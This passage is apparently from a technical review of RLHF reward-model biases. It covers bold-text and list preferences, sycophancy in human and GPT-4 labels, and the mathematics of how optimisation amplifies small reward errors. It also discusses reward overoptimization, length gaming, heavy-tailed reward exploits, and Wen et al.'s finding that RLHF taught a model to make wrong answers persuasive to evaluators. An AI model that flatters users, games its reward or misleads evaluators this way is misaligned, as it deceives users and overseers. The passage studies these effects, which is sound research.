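### Formats that people and GPT-4 prefer

Zhang and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in datasets with human and machine labels. The human labels are votes from Chatbot Arena. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 compares answers from many models with reference answers. In the UltraFeedback training dataset, GPT-4 scores several answers to each prompt. Each cell gives the figure for preferred answers, then the figure for rejected answers.

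| Dataset | Labels from | Average words | Answers with lists | Answers with bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 7.6% / 4.5% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 3.2% / 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically favors these features more than people do. AlpacaEval fits that conclusion, but in UltraFeedback the gaps are slightly smaller than in the human votes. This may be because UltraFeedback's instructions have GPT-4 assess instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately. The three datasets also contain different questions and answers from different models. If the better models in AlpacaEval use more bold text, even an unbiased judge would produce a gap.

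If labels cause biases, a reward model should favour features that are more common among the preferred answers in its training data than among the rejected ones. Figures from Zhang and colleagues allow this check for two models and six features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the 700,000-pair collection, matches its data on all six. It favours bold text, lists, links and an affirmative tone, and disfavours emojis and exclamation marks. The preference can be very strong even when the feature is rare. Bold text appears in 2.4% of the preferred answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones, yet FsfairX picks the bold version in 95.5% of test pairs.

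The second model, Zephyr, learned from UltraFeedback by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make preferred answers likelier and rejected ones less likely, without a separate reward model. Its implied reward for an answer is the logarithm of how much likelier training has made that answer. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, Zephyr's biases agree in direction with its data for only two of the six features, although they call the biases consistent with the data. Zephyr favours exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, but these were slightly rarer among the preferred answers in UltraFeedback. Most of the features differ little in frequency between UltraFeedback's preferred and rejected answers, so a weak match is not very surprising, but it means that these counts do not reliably predict what a model will learn.

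### Removing and adding biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback pairs, changing the training data but not the base model. With the full data, the reward model picked the bold version in 89% of test pairs and the list version in 92.5%. They then deleted every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list and trained again. The two rates fell to 57.5% and 51% in one experiment, and to 49% and 52.5% in another.

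Training the base model without comparisons containing those features nearly eliminated both preferences. This is strong evidence that the model had learned them from the deleted pairs, although the deletion removed 57% of the data, and less training could weaken any learned preference. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so the best causal evidence here concerns machine labels.

Next, Zhang and colleagues added biased pairs to the cleaned data. The two answers in each pair were the same except that one had bold text or a list, and the label always favoured that one.

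| Biased pairs added | Picks the bold version | Picks the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The data contained 71,600 pairs before the deletion, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The first rise for bold text could be chance, but the jump for lists from 51% to 71.5% is too large to be chance.

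Just 0.7% of the data was enough to bias the reward model because the other pairs contained no bold text or lists, so a bonus for those features left the loss on those pairs unchanged. Every pair that was relevant to lists favoured lists, and no difference in content could explain the label. Human data is much more mixed. The experiment shows how quickly a reward model learns a cue when the evidence for it is consistent, but not how much bias a few hundred ordinary human choices would produce.

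The bias carried over to language models trained on these rewards. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five answers, then paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one for DPO. They repeated this with four reward models, and all four resulting language models used more bold text and lists than the starting model. One of the four reward models, the one trained on the cleaned data, had almost no preference for lists when everything else was equal, so the extra lists in that run may have come along with content that it rewarded.

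They also compared a single pass over 60,000 prompts with training in rounds, where the updated language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. One round of 20,000 prompts made bold text and lists about as common as the single pass did, and further rounds made them more common still. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also had a stronger effect than the single pass.

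### What people reward

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined several commercial assistants and existing human preference data, and found evidence that human raters reward sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises their result as showing that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

A much larger set of votes reflects better on human judgment. *The State of HUMAINE*, by the study-recruitment company Prolific, covers data collected up to June 2026. Members of the public in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models about subjects of their choice and then picked a winner. The data includes 51 models, 23,707 people and 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

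Language models scored the conversations for substance, flattery and length. Prolific counts a "taste win" when the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when a longer or more flattering answer wins despite being less effective. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common as cheap wins. Both types are probably a minority of the votes, since Prolific puts the share of contests decided on surface features at 6.6% in its earlier data and close to 9% in more recent data.

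For each feature separately, Prolific calculated how much a one-standard-deviation advantage changes the odds of winning. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The second column of figures adjusts for the overall strength of the two models.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
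| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The adjusted odds ratio of 1.12 turns an even contest into a 53% chance of winning, and the pooled ratio of 1.33 turns it into 57%. So people reward flattery a little even after the adjustment. On the logarithmic scale that such models use, the pooled effect is about two and a half times the adjusted one. Prolific warns that a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger effect. That could happen, because a reward model isn't given the name of the model that wrote an answer and may use flattery as a sign that the answer came from a generally popular model. But Prolific did not train a reward model to test this, and one that recognised substance well would have less reason to rely on flattery.

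Prolific attributes the gap between the two figures to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this seems backwards. If weak models flattered more, flattery would often appear on the losing side, and the pooled figure would be too low. The adjustment reduces the effect, so the more flattering models must on average have been the stronger ones, at least by the scores used here. The adjustment may also remove too much of the effect, since a model that wins votes through flattery will count as strong partly because it flatters.

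The same votes show a mild preference for unjustified confidence. The answer whose confidence better matched the evidence had an odds ratio of 0.91, so it would lose an otherwise even contest about 52% of the time. This resembles the reward models' bias against hedged answers but is far weaker.

Length had a very small negative effect. In the Chatbot Arena votes, however, preferred answers were 20% longer. Both results could hold if people choose longer answers for the information in them, which would also fit their dislike of padding in the counterfactual pairs. A reward model trained on the Arena votes could still learn to favour length itself.

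Much of what decides a human vote remains unexplained. Prolific's best methods predicted the winner from the conversation only about 66% of the time. The company also had a language model explain people's choices, turned the explanations into features such as "names its sources", and scored conversations for these features without revealing the winner. Adding the features made predictions 1.4 points worse, so the plausible explanations had not captured what people wanted. In related work, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) learns readable descriptions of preference data.

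#### A turn of phrase that raters like

Human labels can favour a cue that few people would think to check. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the construction "X rather than Y", which is about seven times as common in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. They measured how an answer's odds of winning change when it contains the phrase, adjusting for length.

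| Dataset | Labels from | Pairs | Odds ratio for "rather than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 7,000 | 1.37 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 22,000 | 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 |

In these datasets, the association is stronger for human labels than for machine labels. This doesn't prove that people like the phrase, because answers that contain it may also draw more careful distinctions, and the analysis adjusts only for length.

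Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore also tested four reward models from the Skywork-V2 series on 424 sentences from research papers. They replaced each "rather than" clause with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. All four models gave the originals a higher average score, and each scored the original higher for 67 to 71% of the sentences. Skywork-V2-8B's reward was 1.13 higher for the originals on average. Some of this difference may reflect the content of the clause, because each replacement also said something different.

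Two of the researchers read the sentences without knowing where they came from. The first found 11.5% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying, and the second found 8.3% annoying. Three of the reward models gave a larger bonus to the uses that annoyed the first researcher than to the other uses. Comparing single answers is a poor way to catch this problem, because a phrase that seems careful once becomes tiresome when repeated throughout a paper.

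The most direct test of the training explanation did not support it. Zamaraeva and colleagues had published versions of the language model Tülu 3 8B, from before and after preference training, write papers from titles and abstracts. With abstracts from 2026, the phrase's rate fell from 0.44 per thousand words before preference training to 0.22 after it. With abstracts from 2019, the rate rose from 0.04 to 0.09. The samples are small, with about 45 papers in each case, and GPT-4o's labels favour the phrase only slightly. Still, a cue that is slightly favoured in the preference data need not become more common in the trained model.

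#### Biases from working conditions

A rater's circumstances may also affect their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, without data, that raters under prolonged stress may come to favor different answers, such as emotionally validating ones. If many raters shift in the same direction, collecting more labels does not average out the shift, and checks on whether raters agree would miss it. Most public evidence of strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

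### What the base model contributes

Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models keep traces of the language models they are built from. They had each reward model score every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary as a possible reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer used the same preference data to train a reward model of each kind, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

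The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On the Skywork data, the gap in values was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs of other data, more data made the gap smaller, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

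Because the data and settings were the same, the remaining differences must come from the base models. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the language models themselves. If p(y) is the probability that Gemma answers with token y, and q(y) is the probability that Llama does, they compute

score(y) = ½ (p(y) + q(y)) · (ln q(y) − ln p(y))

The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is to give the answer. The first factor reduces the influence of tokens that neither model would write. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. The pair of asterisks that marks bold text scored lowest, at −0.51, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39.

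Gemma is much more likely to begin this answer in bold, so the base models also differ in a surface cue. But that result describes what the language models write, and Christian and colleagues did not test whether reward models built on Gemma also favour bold text in other models' answers. In the deletion experiments, the reward models built on Llama 3 had little or no preference for bold text or lists once the relevant pairs were removed, which suggests that this base contributed little to either bias.

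### Which source explains which bias

The earlier results from Fein and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the data's influence with the base model's. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), all reward models in that series trained on the same 26 million pairs, so the Llama and Qwen versions differ mainly in their base. The Allen Institute's reward model also has a Llama base but was trained on different data, perhaps with different settings.

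The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-V2 differ by only three to seven points on agreement with a mistaken user, padded solutions and hedging. The two Llama models differ by 27.5 points on agreement with a mistaken user and by 11.5 on the choice of padded solutions. For these two biases, the developer's data and training seem to matter more than the base model. All three models penalize hedging to a similar degree, so that penalty may come from something they share.

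Human taste is a plausible source of both the hedging penalty and sycophancy. People in the HUMAINE data, for example, slightly preferred unjustified confidence. In both cases the human preference is weak, so it can explain the direction of a reward model's bias more easily than its strength. Labels from LLM judges may add to the flattery, because the judges in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose flattering answers much more often than people did.

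Padding and jargon are harder to attribute to human taste, because people rejected both when the answers differed in little else. A reward model could learn to favour them from human or machine labels if long or technical answers also tend to be better. The labels that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined for jargon came mostly from ArmoRM, and they favoured jargon only slightly.

The preferences for bold text and lists have the clearest origin, at least in the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained, which learned them from comparisons labelled by GPT-4. People also chose structured answers in most counterfactual pairs, so human labels could probably teach a preference for lists too. The base model is the best explanation for differences in values that persist after identical training. Its effect on the surface biases is largely untested, but could be studied by comparing reward models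 trained on identical data from different base models.

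## How optimisation amplifies a small reward error

Raters who choose the answer with a list in 65.5% of comparisons evidently don't want a list every time, but a policy trained on their choices may still learn to write one almost every time, even if the reward model has captured their preference exactly. Training can amplify the preference because it keeps shifting probability towards whatever the raters favour, and the KL weight β largely determines how far the shift goes.

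### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To get the optimised model's probability for an answer, multiply the starting model's probability by a weight exp(r(y)/β), which grows with the answer's reward, and divide by Z. Z is the average weight of answers sampled from the starting model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

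To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

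By this formula, if one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp(d/β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters prefer the first answer with odds of exp(d). Training therefore multiplies the policy's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.2 this is the fifth power, so if raters prefer an answer by 1.9 to 1, training multiplies its odds by about 25.

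Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula to work out which behaviours become more common. Let g(y) = 1 if an answer has some cue and 0 if it doesn't, and write w(y) for the weight exp(r(y)/β). The cue's frequency is E_ref[g] under the starting model and E_ref[g·w]/Z under the optimal policy, where E_ref is an average over the starting model's answers. Since Z = E_ref[w], the difference is

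change in frequency = (E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[w]) / Z = Cov_ref(g, w) / Z

Z is positive, so the cue becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation. The formulas here use the KL weight.)

A cue can covary with reward even if the cue itself doesn't raise the score. If the starting model's answers with lists also tend to contain something else that earns reward, training will make both more common. This may be why Zhang and colleagues saw more lists after training with a reward model that was nearly neutral on lists.

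### A cue that starts at 30%

For a cue that is either present or absent, let p be its starting frequency, and let M₁ and M₀ be the average weights of the answers with and without it. Then

new frequency = p·M₁ / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀)

Suppose that 30% of the starting model's answers have the cue, and that answers with the cue win 65.5% of mixed comparisons, in which only one answer has it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this win rate for structured answers in the Skywork data. Suppose also that all answers with the cue get the same reward and all answers without it get a reward 0.64 lower, which is the Bradley-Terry difference that matches this win rate. At β = 0.2, M₁/M₀ = exp(0.64/0.2), which is about 25. The odds of the cue rise from 0.43 to 10.6, and its frequency from 30% to about 91%. The table shows the results for other values of β and for a weaker preference.

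| KL weight β | Cue wins 55% of mixed comparisons | Cue wins 65.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The KL penalty does little to stop this because the cue was already common. A policy that always used the cue, and otherwise wrote as before, would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.2. At β = 0.2, the penalty would be 0.24 units of reward, while the average reward would rise by 0.7 × 0.64, or 0.45. The penalty limits a rare cue much more effectively. If the starting model used triple spaces in one answer in a million, the same bonus would raise that to only about 25 in a million.

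Assuming constant reward within each group is a strong simplification, but the result is the same if rewards vary within each group, provided that the two groups have the same distribution of rewards apart from a shift of 0.64. Everything except the shift then cancels out of M₁/M₀.

When answers with and without the cue differ in more than their average reward, the strength of optimisation can determine whether the cue becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. In a version with illustrative numbers, every answer with the cue scores 1, while 99% of the answers without it score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Answers with the cue have a much higher average reward, and at β = 1 the cue's frequency rises from 30% to about 49%. At β = 0.2, the rare answers that score 3 have such large weights that they dominate M₀, and the cue's frequency falls to 0.2%. The difference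 in average reward therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak. Then exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the cue's frequency changes by approximately p(1 − p)/β times that difference.

The exact change is p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z, which also contains the factor p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own answer, whatever the user believes, will drift very little, because its p is close to zero when g marks agreement with a false belief. How close p must be to zero depends on the reward. With the factor of 25 from the example, a model that agrees with a mistaken user 1% of the time would end up doing so 20% of the time, while a model that starts at 0.01% would reach only 0.25%.

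### Amplification without any training

Best-of-N selection amplifies cues too. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, the chance that y beats N − 1 other random answers is U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies each answer's probability by N · U(y)^(N−1), and Shapira and colleagues obtain

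change in frequency = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward ranks the answers, so a tiny bonus for the cue has a large effect if it decides the order. In the extreme case, every answer with the cue outranks every answer without it. The selected answer then lacks the cue only if all N draws lack it, so it has the cue with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the cue's frequency in a single draw. If p is 30%, this probability is 51% at N = 2, 76% at N = 4 and 99.7% at N = 16.

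Real answers also differ in other ways that affect their rewards, which weakens the effect of the cue. If those differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the cue adds 0.64 to the reward, the best of 16 answers has the cue about 56% of the time. Best-of-N with modest N can therefore amplify the cue considerably less than training at β = 0.2, but only when the reward model responds strongly to other differences between answers.

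### When raters' preferences become a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also ask which human preferences would teach a reward model to favour agreement in the first place. They use only mixed pairs, with one answer y₁ that agrees with the user's false belief and one answer y₀ that corrects it. For the Bradley-Terry model, their bias statistic is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln[P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)]

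Each term is the difference in reward that would explain how often raters choose y₁ over y₀. If a Bradley-Terry model can fit the preferences exactly, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. With enough data, the reward model then favours agreement on average if and only if B is positive.

B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most mixed comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat any correction 65% of the time, and the other 20%, perhaps because they are extremely servile, win only 5% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 53% of mixed comparisons overall, but B is 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09, so very weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer.

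A negative B doesn't rule out amplification at the KL weights in the example, because stronger optimisation can discard the servile answers and keep the agreeing answers that raters like. With these numbers, agreement already increases at β = 1, and at β = 0.2 it rises from 30% to about 88%.

When no set of scores fits the preferences, B can be positive even though the reward model favours answers that don't agree. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. Agreement has a B of 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model gives agreeing answers a slightly lower average reward than the others. They prove that the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of the others is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons and the true and predicted probabilities all lie between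 δ and 1 − δ. If those probabilities stay between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, any B above about 0.22 guarantees that agreeing answers get a higher average reward.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since a mistaken user would then be grading corrections of their own mistake. Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE collect votes this way. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture by comparing reward models trained on prompt writers' labels with those trained on other raters' labels.

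### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that adds a user's opinion to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the assistant's earlier answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

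The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models regardless of size.

Some of this tilt may have little to do with false beliefs. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone as well as the verdict, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Their prompts also include 1,817 in which the user suggests the correct answer, and in one printed example the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour. If such prompts count towards the 30–40%, the figure overstates how often the reward models prefer a falsehood.

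Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They separated the prompts on which a reward model favoured agreement from those on which it favoured correction, then used the same reward model to pick the best of N answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the first set of prompts and less sycophantic on the second.

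This result follows partly from the mathematics, because best-of-N must amplify whatever ranks highly in its pool of answers. The test was still informative because the researchers had measured the bias on answers that other models wrote to instructions, and it might not have carried over to answers written without them. An average gap also doesn't necessarily predict what happens among the top-scoring answers.

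A published model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the version it started from. This is weaker evidence for the mechanism because Shapira and colleagues did not train that model themselves on one of the three reward models they had measured. If its reward model, like those three, favoured correction on most prompts, the overall rise would need another explanation, such as larger reward gaps on the prompts where it favoured agreement.

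The theory assumes that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that the optimiser reaches π* exactly. Real reward models learn from finite samples and real training runs stop early, so the 91% in the example is the result training would reach if run to completion, not a forecast for any particular run. Without a KL penalty, which corresponds to the limit as β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, but the result of an actual run depends on its other restraints and when it stops.

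Normalising rewards also changes the effective β. Dividing every reward by a standard deviation s has the same effect in the formula as multiplying β by s. If s is 0.25, a nominal β of 0.2 acts like 0.05, at which even a cue that wins 55% of mixed comparisons reaches 96%. A theory of actual training runs would have to account for such details. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training pipelines.

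### The smallest penalty that stops the drift

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from every answer that agrees. Shapira and colleagues work out how large it must be to keep agreement from rising above its starting frequency:

λ = max(0, β · ln(M₁/M₀))

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with constant rewards, ln(M₁/M₀) = 0.64/β, so the penalty is 0.64 at every β and exactly cancels the bonus. When the groups have different spreads, the right penalty changes with β, so a developer who changed the KL weight would have to tune the penalty again.

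This penalty produces the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the one ordinary training would reach, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but not the relative probabilities within each group. The policy would therefore still reflect a reward model's preference for a clear correction over a muddled one.

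Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of compute and might not generalise, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They have not tested either version. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement even when an answer only implies it, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. It also requires prompts on which the developer knows the user is wrong, because applying it to every prompt would discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. The penalty only keeps agreement at the starting model's rate, so any sycophancy from before training remains.

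### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A common cue gets past the KL penalty because the policy can use it more often without moving far from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a different failure, in which a policy almost never exploits the reward model but gains an enormous reward when it does. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

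e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. This policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high reward.

For instance, suppose that the chance of an answer scoring above x is 1/x³ for large x. The starting model then scores above 10,000 once in a trillion answers. A policy that does so once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.02. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could raise the average by more than 0.2 for the same divergence. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy writes the other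 999 of every thousand answers as the starting model would, so its average quality hardly changes. When true quality is light-tailed, the gain in quality must shrink to zero as the KL divergence does, however high the learned reward climbs.

These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which might also improve quality. They think the bad outcome is more plausible when a developer caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. A policy at the cap can still adopt more extreme exploits by giving up a little quality elsewhere.

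Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences that one of the reward models would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find something worse, and the test covered only two reward models from 2024 or earlier.

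A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but light tails alone don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps improving as β falls if quality has no upper limit, quality and error are both light-tailed, and the error is independent of quality. They expect the error in real reward models to depend on quality, which would explain why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered quality.

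In an example from their paper, a slight dependence of the reward model's error on answer quality is enough to remove the benefit of strong selection. The model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, and its errors on middling answers average zero but vary twice as much as quality does. Selecting answers that score above a moderate threshold picks out good ones. As the threshold rises, more of the selected answers are middling ones whose scores were raised by error, and their average quality falls back to that of unselected answers.

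## What models learn when trained on biased rewards

Strong optimisation against a flawed reward can lower quality, but theory alone can't show when a real training run reaches that point. Finding it requires comparing the reward with a measure of true quality, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a second reward model in place of human judges.

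### Reward rises while quality falls

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy by best-of-N or PPO. They scored the resulting answers with both models. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

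Simple curves fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be constants that depend on the proxy. The gain in gold score is

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·ln d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the distance is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times its value there. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the curves hold that far out, a developer who optimises that far past the peak loses all the gains from optimisation.

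For best-of-N, the researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula's predictions held. The extrapolation is smaller than the sixtyfold increase in N suggests, because the KL divergence of best-of-N, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N, rises only from about 6 to about 10.

Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times did not help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable policy was no quicker to exploit the proxy in this comparison.

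The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, widening the gap between apparent and real improvement. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances V and W. Each extra unit of proxy score then adds V/(V + W) units of quality on average. If the noise has half the variance of quality, two thirds of each apparent gain is real on average. Average quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls as the score rises. A falling gold score therefore means the proxy's errors don't follow this pattern, for instance because they are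 larger on some kinds of answers than on others.

The gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment counts any bias it has, including a bias toward surface cues, as quality. If the gold model overrates length, a policy that pads its answers will seem to improve on both scores. The experiment measures only the damage from copying the gold model's preferences imperfectly. Any damage from bias in the human labels behind the gold model would be additional.

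Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 when they trained policies directly on preference data. It also notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but did not identify a scaling law for it. A developer therefore can't use these curves to determine how far a policy can safely move with, say, 50,000 comparisons.

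### How much of the improvement was length

A policy may gain reward mostly by writing longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three open preference datasets and used them for RLHF. The answers grew longer. To find out how much of the higher reward came from the extra length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training.

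In a hypothetical case, half of a model's answers are short and score 0, and half are long and score 1, for an average of 0.5. After training, all its answers are long and score 1.1. The average has risen by 0.6, but long answers score only 0.1 higher than before. The other 0.5 comes from writing long answers every time. Singhal and colleagues found that a large part of the gain in their own runs came from this shift to longer answers.

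In another experiment, rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model that ordinary RLHF had achieved. However, a language model imitating human raters judged that improvement. Either RLHF had taught the policy little besides length, or it had taught other things that the evaluator couldn't detect. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because an evaluator that shares the reward's bias would count that bias as improvement.

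The finding is specific to the reward models of its time. Zhang and colleagues later saw a bias towards bold text and lists pass from reward model to policy in much the same way, but the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to padded mathematics solutions. Training a policy on one of those models would favour shorter solutions, even where a reader needed the extra steps. Rubric feedback can also bring back the pressure towards longer answers, as Microsoft AI found.

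### Wrong answers that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studies a change that is much harder to notice than an increase in answer length. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct. The answers were either responses to questions about long reading passages or solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew which answers were right, so they could check both the evaluators and the model.

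After RLHF, the evaluators were more likely to accept the model's answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they judged to be right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

The researchers used a standard training procedure and did not ask the model to deceive anyone. The result could occur without the model intending to deceive. Training makes persuasive wrong answers more common if they get more reward than clumsy ones, just as it does with lists. The time limit probably made the effect larger, since a careful reader with an hour would catch more mistakes, but paid raters rarely have that long.

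This kind of error also weakens an obvious remedy, collecting fresh labels on the trained model's own answers. The people labeling those answers would now be more easily fooled, so a reward model trained on their labels would learn to reward persuasive wrong answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

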